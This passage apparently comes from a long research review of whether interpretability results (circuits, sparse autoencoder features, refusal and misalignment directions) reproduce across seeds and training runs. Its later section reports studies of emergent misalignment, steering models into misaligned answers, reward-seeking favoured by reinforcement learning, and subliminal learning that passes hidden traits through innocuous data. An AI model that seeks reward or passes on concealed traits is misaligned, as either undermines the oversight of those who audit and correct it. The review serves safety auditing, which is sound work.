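Sun and Toneva checked the test on transformers they programmed by hand to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sorted the list and two looked for duplicates. Networks running the same program had high scores. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another but 0.01 with the duplicate-finding ones. On the "John and Mary" task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family but 0.13 between them, in line with earlier reports that the two families use different circuits.

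These experiments do not compare seeds, and modular addition shows why doing so could be difficult. A wave of frequency 3 is not a linear function of waves of frequency 17, so two networks with different frequencies would probably score near 0 even if both followed McCracken and colleagues' algorithm. The variants would not help, because altering unused components does not change the frequencies. A low score could therefore mean that the networks use different algorithms, or that they use the same algorithm with different details. The test also requires knowing which components are unimportant, and for language models this has to be found by a circuit search.

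### When the search itself varies

Circuit searches can find different circuits in the same model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran 75 searches on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy a sequence, so that after seeing A B C D and later A B C, they should predict D. The researchers drew tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixed sample, and ran each search three times. The search program, ACDC, treats attention heads and other components as points in a graph and removes the connections, or edges, whose loss affects the output least.

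The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger, but the model may still handle both kinds of token in much the same way. Edges found with one frequency band also helped on the others, and in every model above 70 million weights, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches within one band returned different edges that performed the same function.

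Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If either of two routes can carry a signal, the program can remove one but must then keep the other, and a small change in the examples can determine which one it keeps. Their method can detect real differences, since it found circuits that differed in both structure and function in six small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. But it could have missed differences at particular positions in the text or between features inside one component.

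Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections the search rejected. This can hide the problem, because it raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Like sparse autoencoder training, a circuit search therefore needs to be repeated on one model before it is used to compare two. Suppose the circuits from two seeds share 60% of their edges after the heads have been matched. If two searches on the same seed also give circuits that share only 60%, the comparison gives no evidence that the seeds differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating each search and keeping the edges that most repeats select. For retrained models, this would have to be done for each seed separately before comparing them.

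## Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features twice

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one model fails on a retrained copy unless someone first rotates the copy's activity. In a simpler experiment, researchers record the activity of one fixed model and train the SAE on it several times, each time from new random weights, so any disagreement between the runs comes from the SAE.

### The SAE objective

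For a layer's activity h, the encoder computes the latents' activity z:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Here W_enc and b_enc are adjustable weights and biases, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activity:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. Training minimises

(squared distance between h and ĥ) + α × (sum of the entries of z)

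The last term, an L1 penalty, is the original way to keep z sparse. Many newer SAEs instead use TopK, which keeps the k largest entries of z, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.

A dictionary usually has many more latents than the activity has dimensions, so without sparsity it could rebuild h in infinitely many ways. Sparsity removes much of this freedom, but not always all of it. For example, if an SAE may use two latents at once, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds the point (3, 1) as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), while one with (1, 0) and (2, 1) rebuilds it as 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (2, 1). Under TopK, both have zero error. An L1 penalty favors the second dictionary on this point, because once every direction is scaled to length 1, the entries of z add up to about 3.24 instead of 4. Weight decay similarly separates networks that fit the data equally well.

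### How many latents two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) matched latents one to one by cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings matched the same two latents, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance in hundreds of dimensions, but two directions that similar can still be about 46 degrees apart.

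Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the output of a feedforward layer in a Pythia model with 160 million weights, shared 42% of their latents. Every SAE saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order. For a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, the share was 30%. Most pairs of latents were either close matches or nearly unrelated.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one run, and the trend suggested that some would never be matched. Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could identify the text that activates it with 86.5% accuracy. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity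 of 0.10 and responded to stray characters inside words.

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell when they enlarged the dictionary or let more latents be active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. These results fit earlier studies that found over 90% of latents shared on GPT-2, since those studies used smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty.

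Training SAEs from the same seed can hide the problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the team's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped another group match features between neighbouring layers. A shared seed could also explain the surprisingly close match between McCann's dictionaries.

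Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reached a much more hopeful conclusion about a Pythia model of the same size. Their score is

average over matched pairs of |aᵢ·bⱼ| / (length of aᵢ × length of bⱼ)

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the decoder directions of two paired latents. TopK SAEs scored about 0.80.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The 0.80 is an average similarity that ignores the encoder, while the 42% is the share of latents that match under a stricter test that includes it. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents, worked on the residual stream, and chose each SAE's settings to maximize consistency. Their result is achievable with careful tuning, but a researcher who wasn't aiming for consistency would probably get something closer to the 42%.

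In their data, the rarest latents were also the least reliable. The 127 that were active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most frequent. Latents with similar directions usually had similar content too. A language model rated how alike the explanations of paired latents were on a scale from 1 to 10, and the pairs closest in direction averaged 8.28, while the most distant averaged 1.71.

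### Which latents come back

Two runs can show only that a latent matched or did not. To estimate how often each one returns, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each had 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. The order of the data was also the same in every run. For each latent i in one SAE they computed

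reappearance probability = (number of other SAEs with a latent at similarity 0.7 or more to latent i) / 95

This rule compares only decoder directions and lets several latents share a partner. Switching to one-to-one pairing barely changed which latents matched.

The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, but few latents were near the average. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its reappearance probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. They give two slightly different sets of figures for this setting, with 45% or 52% of latents stable and 8% or 10% unstable.

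Unstable latents tend to activate on spelling, such as words that start with "wr" or "Tro", while stable ones more often activate on how words function, such as reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic explanations for unstable latents, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 classified 100 latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

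Gerasimov and colleagues then measured what each group contributes by setting some latents to zero. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the team removed four unstable latents for every stable one to more than offset the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable latents still hardly affected the reconstruction, and when the team fed the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2, its next-word loss rose only modestly. Removing the smaller number of stable latents did much more damage.

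This is reassuring for anyone who wants a general description of the layer, but less so for someone looking for a particular feature, because both figures are averages over ordinary web text. A latent active on one token in a million could be essential to some rare behaviour and still barely affect either average.

More training did not remove the unstable group. Its share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even after ten billion tokens. It also varied widely between models and layers:

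| Model and layer | Unstable with 16,384 latents | Unstable with 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 2.0% |

A larger dictionary made features less reproducible in three of these rows and more reproducible in the fourth, so Paulo and Belrose's finding about dictionary size does not hold in every case.

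As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few latents were stable, but many still received high scores for automatic explanations. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that a latent reflects anything the model has learned, and retraining the SAE to see whether the latent reappears is a better test.

### Stable subspaces with unstable directions

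An unstable latent could be noise, or it could be one of many ways to describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for the second possibility by studying all the unstable latents of a run together. They measured effective rank, which counts the directions a set of vectors spans but gives less weight to directions the set barely uses. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the unstable latents had an effective rank of roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable latents.

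The subspace of unstable latents from one run was also a good approximation to the subspace from another. That alone proves little, because a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture about 59% of any set of vectors in this space. For better evidence, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one run. It did about as well on another run, with an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of around 0.7. Labelling every latent unstable would have scored only about 0.2. So unstable latents occupy a recognisable region of the space, though this region has hundreds of dimensions and is low-dimensional only in a relative sense.

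They then built artificial data to show how this could happen. In a 32-dimensional space, they created 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 that lay in one plane. Each example was the sum of eight features. Across seeds, TopK SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

The reason is that any direction in a plane is a combination of any two others that are not parallel. An SAE can rebuild points in the same plane from many different sets of directions, like the two dictionaries for (3, 1), and the random start influences which set it learns.

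The experimental results don't quite fit this explanation. Two random directions in a plane are within 46 degrees of each other about a quarter of the time, so a latent in the plane would almost certainly be that close to at least one of 20 others. Only a quarter of the latents reappeared, so either very few latents in each run were in the plane or their directions pointed partly out of it. Gerasimov and colleagues report that the subspaces from different runs were clearly more alike than chance, which is a weaker claim than that every run recovered the plane exactly.

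The individual features could still be estimated from the data. For examples with only one unstable latent active, the researchers added the reconstruction error to that latent's direction to estimate the true feature. They then clustered these estimates, and the cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the original latents were. The method relied on knowing how many features lay in the plane, which nobody knows for a real model. The researchers caution that their example shows one way instability can arise and does not prove that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way.

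### When the data determine the dictionary

The plane shows how a dictionary can fail to be unique. Song and colleagues use a theorem from signal processing to show when it is unique. Suppose every input is exactly a sum of at most k of the dictionary's directions, and no two different combinations of k or fewer directions give the same point. Then a rich enough set of examples determines the whole dictionary, up to the order and scale of its directions. For n directions, a suitable set needs no more than

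k × (number of ways to choose k directions out of n)²

examples. In their test there were 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time, so the formula gives 3 × 560², or 940,800. TopK SAEs needed far fewer. With 50,000 examples their latents had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features, against 0.63 for SAEs with an L1 penalty.

This test matched the SAE's size and sparsity to those of the data's true features, which nobody can do for a language model. In another test, Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 true features. Its latents had a similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but two runs had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other, because the spare latents let each run learn different near-copies of the same features. Two runs can therefore disagree even when both have found the true features. With 80 latents for 800 features, similarity to the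 true features fell to 0.75 and similarity between runs fell to 0.60.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, extend this kind of argument to dictionaries that are too small. They assume that a model's representations really are sparse sums of fixed "atomic" features. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, any smaller dictionary that still describes every input exactly must use at least twice as many features on some input. They also prove that an SAE with m latents and suitable sparsity, trained close enough to its best possible loss, recovers every feature i for which

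pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is how often feature i is active, T(m) is the total frequency of all features after the m most common, and C is a constant. Common features come first, and larger dictionaries add rarer ones. This fits the finding that frequent latents are the most reproducible.

The theory also explains latents that mix several features. If trees and sidewalks nearly always appear together, a very small dictionary may use one latent for both to save space, while a larger one can separate them. Peng and colleagues found such a latent in a dictionary of 4,096 latents. It responded to both mathematical transforms and the Transformers film franchise, and a much larger dictionary had a separate latent for each.

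They tested the theory on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers, using SAE dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary. When they trained two SAEs on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the directions matched. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, usually none of the directions matched, and never more than 15% did.

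These tests vary the size of the dictionary and the data rather than the seed, so they do not overturn Paulo and Belrose's result. They are also most informative about common features. The 3,000 or so directions that persist from the dictionary of 4,096 would make up only about 2% of the largest dictionary, and the test does not measure how reproducible the other 98% are.

All these theorems require small sets of feature directions to be linearly independent. No three directions in a plane are, so the theorems do not apply to the plane in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, and the two lines of work are compatible. Neither establishes how many features in a real model are crowded together in this way.

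### Ways to make SAEs agree

The simplest remedy may be a different kind of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on GPT-2, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
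| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 penalty gives by far the most stable dictionary, but it needs 91 active latents to reconstruct the activations about as well as TopK does with 32. JumpReLU looks like a good compromise, since it reconstructs them as well as TopK and has a third as many unstable latents.

Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with TopK the most consistent. This may be partly due to how they score rarely active latents. Their L1 dictionaries contained many, and each one lowers the average score. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an extra loss that revives inactive latents, which could have prevented this problem in their L1 dictionaries. Neither group tested this explanation, so it is unclear whether either ranking would hold on a new model.

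Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the SAE's squared weights, the remedy that the theory of weight decay would suggest. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this raised the share of live latents found across three seeds from 1.9% to 22.5%. A latent counts as live if its encoder and decoder directions still roughly agree. The gain depended on starting the decoder as a copy of the encoder and keeping every decoder direction at length 1. Without them, the penalty raised the share only to 2.9%.

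On a Pythia model with 70 million weights, the penalty raised the share of reproducible latents from under 2% to about 35%, but it also left about 90% of the latents dead. In the sparsest setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 remained, so the number of reproducible latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than the percentages suggest. The share without the penalty was also unusually low compared with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found in a larger Pythia model.

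Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents might do as well, but they did not run that comparison. They cite a similar result by Martin-Linares and Ling, who repeatedly retrained an SAE, kept only the latents with the most influence on the next word, and ended with a core of 197 out of about 65,000.

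The penalty also seemed to make latents more useful for steering, which had the expected effect in 13.0% of trials, up from 6.3%. But the 13.0% figure excludes latents without a valid automatic explanation, which made up 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised SAE. Counting all of those as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%.

Another approach is to pool the latents of several independently trained SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues did this, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training on about two million tokens, the new dictionary reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. On four standard tests of usefulness, two scores rose slightly and two fell slightly.

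Pooling requires several training runs, although a modest number was enough. The further training also made some latents less reproducible again, which suggests that the less stable directions help reconstruction. Pooling improves stability partly by leaving out the latents that vary between runs, so it doesn't help find rare features that appear in only some runs.

Other remedies reduced accuracy more. Giving extra weight to low-variance directions in the activity reduced instability but made the reconstruction much worse. Fel and colleagues had stabilised SAEs for vision models by tying each latent to examples from the data, but Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions with this method on text.

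### Consistency and faithfulness

Song and colleagues want researchers to report a consistency score with every SAE, broken down by how often latents are active. They accept that a single run is enough for exploration, but argue that researchers making claims about causes or safety should state how stable the features are, because a circuit built from features that change between runs is hard to verify. They argue that stability matters even if SAE features are merely a convenient description, as Paulo and Belrose believe, because such a description is more useful if it stays the same across runs.

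Consistency can't be the only goal, though. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time it runs on the same data, but few people think those directions are the features a model uses.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give this objection in more detail in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method takes apart a model's weights instead of its activity, writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces that each read from one direction and write to another. The pieces are trained to add up to the original matrix, with as few as possible needed for any given input. Training also searches for the most damaging way to remove the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly, and penalises any change this causes in the output.

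They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. For comparison they trained transcoders, SAE-like tools that predict a feedforward layer's output from its input. Cross-layer transcoders let each latent contribute to several later layers. The table shows how similar each piece or latent is, on average, to its closest counterpart in a run from another seed:

| Method | Training goal | Average best similarity |
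|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | Match each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Match each layer's output | 0.61 |
| Transcoder | Match the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Match the model's final output | 0.35 |
| Weight pieces, reading directions | Match the model's final output | 0.52 |
| Weight pieces, writing directions | Match the model's final output | 0.48 |

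Untrained weight pieces scored about 0.13. Changing the training goal had a large effect, as the same kind of transcoder dropped from 0.81 to 0.44 when it was trained to match only the final output. This fits the earlier results on whole networks.

At a given sparsity, the transcoders with the highest scores reproduced the model's behaviour less well than the weight pieces did, so Bushnaq and colleagues did not conclude that these transcoders were the best tool. The transcoders trained on the final output were also sensitive to the kind of input they received. Some had adapted to the errors of transcoders in earlier layers, and others had adapted to clean input. Giving each group the other's kind of input made the damage to the model's predictions 3 to 20 times larger. The weight pieces did about equally well with either kind.

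They call consistency desirable, other things being equal, but think that faithfulness to the model's computation is probably closer to the real goal. A network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case training with different seeds would produce different ones, none of them wrong. This would make a failed comparison hard to interpret, because two faithful descriptions could disagree as much as two mistaken ones.

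Training runs may agree more easily when the search is narrower. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, searched the same four-layer model only for the pieces that process two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". Runs with two different seeds found strongly similar pieces, especially in their reading directions. When they analysed each line separately, they again found 69 of the 77 pieces from the joint search.

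Vigouroux and Sharkey also tested faithfulness directly, in a larger model with twelve layers. They took the pieces specific to "import numpy as" and those specific to "import pandas as" and swapped the directions they write to. The model then completed the first line with "pd" and the second with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Neither the training goal nor the seed was chosen to make this edit work, so its success is good evidence that the pieces do what they appear to do. But they compared seeds only in the smaller model, so it is unknown whether pieces from a second run in the larger one would allow the same edit.

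## Refusal, deception and other safety-relevant structure across runs

An auditor would care most about the small set of directions and circuits tied to refusing harmful requests, deceiving users or acting against their interests. Studies of whether this structure recurs differ in what they repeat. Some repeat only the measurement on one finished model, others fine-tune one pre-trained model several times, and very few repeat pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning runs start from the same pre-trained weights, and therefore the same axes and attention heads, so they are much more likely to agree.

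### How researchers estimate a direction

The usual method is the subtraction that McCann used to make steering vectors:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Two harmful prompts produce the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two harmless ones produce (1, 0) and (1, 2). Subtracting the harmless average, (1, 1), from the harmful average, (4, 1), gives the direction (3, 0). A new prompt's score is how far its activation lies along this direction. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers steer the model with it and check whether it refuses more often. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) used 256 pairs of prompts and divided the difference by the typical size of the layer's activations, because activations grow from layer to layer.

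The subtraction picks up any difference between the two sets of prompts. If the harmful prompts mention weapons and the harmless ones mention recipes, the direction may just separate those topics. Nguyen and colleagues also cite evidence that refusal occupies several directions, in which case the average only approximates them. Two runs could have the same refusal directions and still give different averages.

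For deception, the same subtraction compares deceptive answers with honest ones, which usually differ in wording as well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) avoids this problem for misalignment in general. The model reads the same response twice, once after an instruction that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations over the response must therefore come from the description of the speaker. A similar design might isolate deception, but the comparisons between runs below concern refusal and general misalignment, so they are only indirect evidence about deception.

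### Variation within one finished model

A direction can score well on a test without reflecting anything the model has learned. In an exploratory study, Maruyama and Pace estimated directions for several kinds of harmful content at 39 checkpoints of a single training run of Olmo 3 7B, an open language model. The probability that a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one was already about 0.9 near the start of training, when the weights were almost random. After they had the test prompts reworded, early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Most of the early success had come from individual words. Two retrained models could therefore both do well on a probe like this even if they had learned different things or nothing.

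Estimates of which components matter can also change with the choice of prompts. Nguyen and colleagues ranked each model's components by their effect on refusal, then repeated the ranking on resampled prompts. The rank correlation was 0.93 for one version of Gemma 2 9B and only 0.39 for another. The top components had a clear effect throughout, but their order was sometimes unreliable even without retraining.

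Refusals also vary without any change in training seed, because a chatbot normally picks each word at random according to its probabilities. A sampling seed fixes those picks. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of sampling seed and temperature, the setting that controls how random the picks are. For 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the decision on whether to refuse changed between combinations. The most unstable prompts were mainly requests for copyrighted text. The figure also depends on which model judges the answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 32% with one judge model and 27% with another.

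A single answer matched the majority decision for its prompt 92.4% of the time. Two single tests of one unchanged model could therefore disagree on up to about 15% of prompts, so a gap of that size between two retrained models would not show that retraining had changed their refusals. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the program always picks the most likely word, reduces the problem, but Larsen still saw changes on 9.5% of prompts, possibly from rounding differences on the GPU. Nguyen and colleagues ran one Gemma checkpoint twice at temperature zero on matched hardware, and 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

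### Separate fine-tunes of one model

Most of the evidence on misalignment directions concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned a language model on insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Later researchers produced the effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

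Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, report that Soligo and colleagues found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models and used a direction from one model to suppress misaligned behaviour in another. Using published medical, financial and sports fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf reports that separately trained misaligned models share a direction with a similarity of 0.90, against a baseline of 0.11. This baseline is fairly demanding, since two random directions in the model's 5,120 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.014.

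The match probably arose because the structure existed before fine-tuning. Nadaf applied the reckless-and-cautious comparison to the original model in four subject areas and kept four directions for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random ones. Subspaces for writing style overlapped more, at 0.80, so overlap between subject areas is not specific to misalignment. But only about 18% of the shared reckless-speaker subspace lay inside the shared style subspace.

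Nadaf also found that adding the subspace to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases. Removing it throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked more than the spread of misalignment.

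Haseeb and Tahir asked whether the misaligned models also use the same components. They fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model, with three billion weights, once on each of the three kinds of bad advice. For each result they estimated a misalignment direction v at layer 23, then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original. If h is the layer's activation, a head's score is

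cos(h after the copy, v) − cos(h before the copy, v)

where cos is the cosine similarity. Three heads were among the top five of 368 in all three models. Three random sets of five would almost never have even one head in common.

They then replaced each model's top five heads with the original versions:

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
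|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one misaligned model to another, this restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

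These results come from nine test prompts, with 16 answers to each. Haseeb and Tahir also estimated all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written, so some of the agreement could come from the shared text. The main limit on applying these results to retraining is that all three models began as copies of one network, which is the only reason "head 1 of layer 21" means the same thing in each. Head numbers and axes don't correspond between separately pre-trained models, so comparing their directions directly would probably show little similarity even if the models had equivalent structure.

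### Different post-training methods

Developers teach models to refuse during post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Nguyen and colleagues compared three methods on the base models Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate good answers. The second is supervised fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether the request is safe. The third, ORPO, trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

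Each method changed the refusal direction from the base model's, and the new directions also differed from one another. In all three models, the directions from plain imitation and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from the reasoning method. In Gemma, for example, the cosine similarity between plain imitation and ORPO fell only from 0.8 to 0.72 in the later layers. The components that most affected refusal also differed. In Llama, the largest effect came from a single attention head after plain imitation, but from a feedforward layer after training with reasoning.

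Nguyen and colleagues do not report repeating each combination with several training seeds, so the size of these differences is hard to judge. Two runs of plain imitation might also have ended with somewhat different directions. The consistent pattern is better evidence, because the same method would be the odd one out in all three models by chance only one time in nine. The amount of data does not explain the pattern, because ORPO used fewer examples than the other two and still ended up close to plain imitation.

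A direction from one stage of training can keep working at a later stage. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports a test of this on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the base model's refusal direction to a version with supervised fine-tuning made it refuse 85% of inputs, more than the same direction achieved in the base model itself. The direction worked less well in the Instruct version, which had also had preference training. The paper suggests that the fine-tuned version may just refuse more readily. A test of this kind reflects both how well the two models' directions match and how easily the receiving model refuses.

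A model can stop behaving safely even when these directions remain intact. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports that some changes to a model's safety training collapse or rotate the directions, while others leave them in place even though the model now complies with harmful requests.

### Whether reinforcement learning selects the same traits

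In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the scores consistently favour some trait, separate runs should tend to acquire it even when their details differ. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what will be scored and aims for that.

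Variety in training environments could matter because it limits how often a narrow trick can earn a reward. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, spread evenly over the environments. A trick that works in only one environment has 1,000 chances to earn a reward if there are ten environments, but only ten chances if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere has 10,000 chances in both cases.

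*Physics of RL*, an essay built on a toy model, similarly predicts that enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate by the end, even if it is very rare at first. In the model, the variety required grows roughly as a power of how rare reward-seeking was at the start.

Both predictions are about behaviour. Two runs could both produce reward-seeking models that represent this tendency along unrelated directions, much as networks that learn modular addition can use the same method with different frequencies.

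Different seeds can also lead reinforcement learning to produce very different models. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter Qwen model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, Zhong asked the model what reward it wanted, from 0 to 9, and used that number as the reward. The question had two wordings, with 30 seeds for each. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5. Afterwards, the models from some runs called themselves Llama-3, one called itself the "Guardian Angel of China", and others claimed to have feelings or produced strings of hyphenated words.

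Zhong describes this as a toy project, and it is not a fair test of the framework's prediction because the models set their own rewards. No outside standard pushed the runs toward the same result, and a small early preference could reinforce itself. The project does show that a shared starting model and identical prompts are not enough to make a trait recur across runs.

### Subliminal learning and repeated pre-training

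The most direct evidence that some structure is specific to a particular run comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then filtered out everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. The student often came to prefer cats too, but attempts to pass traits between models with different starting weights failed.

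Their theory gives a reason, which is easiest to see for one small training step. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the table of slopes recording how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, with step size η, its weights move by

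step = η × JᵀJd

and the overlap of this step with the teacher's change is

d · step = η × (length of Jd)²

This can't be negative, whatever the inputs are. Learning to copy the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student closer to the teacher, or at worst neither closer nor further away, even if the numbers are unrelated to cats. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and its outputs already differ from the teacher's for unrelated reasons, so the guarantee no longer holds.

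Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The rank of the addition limits how many independent directions it can use. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats passed to the student most strongly at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. Both faded at higher ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trainable. The effect also depended on context. At rank 32, a student trained with Qwen's default instructions mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given those instructions again, but in only 12.9% without them.

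Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, because they produced the effect in a small Pythia model while training all of its weights with plain gradient descent. They also varied pre-training, using PolyPythias models that share starting weights but read the training text in a different order, as well as models that differ in both. In a second family, OLMo, they compared models trained on different collections of text.

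They trained students under many settings and counted those whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. The gains are the median increase in the animal's probability among those successful students, in percentage points:

| What teacher and student share | Pythia: successful students | Pythia: gain | OLMo: successful students | OLMo: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
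| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data order (Pythia) or text collection (OLMo) only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more successes than chance would produce, so transfer does not require shared starting weights. One Pythia student that shared neither starting weights nor data order with its teacher gained 61.1 points. But transfer was much stronger within a single model, which suggests that much of what the student learns depends on the details of one run.

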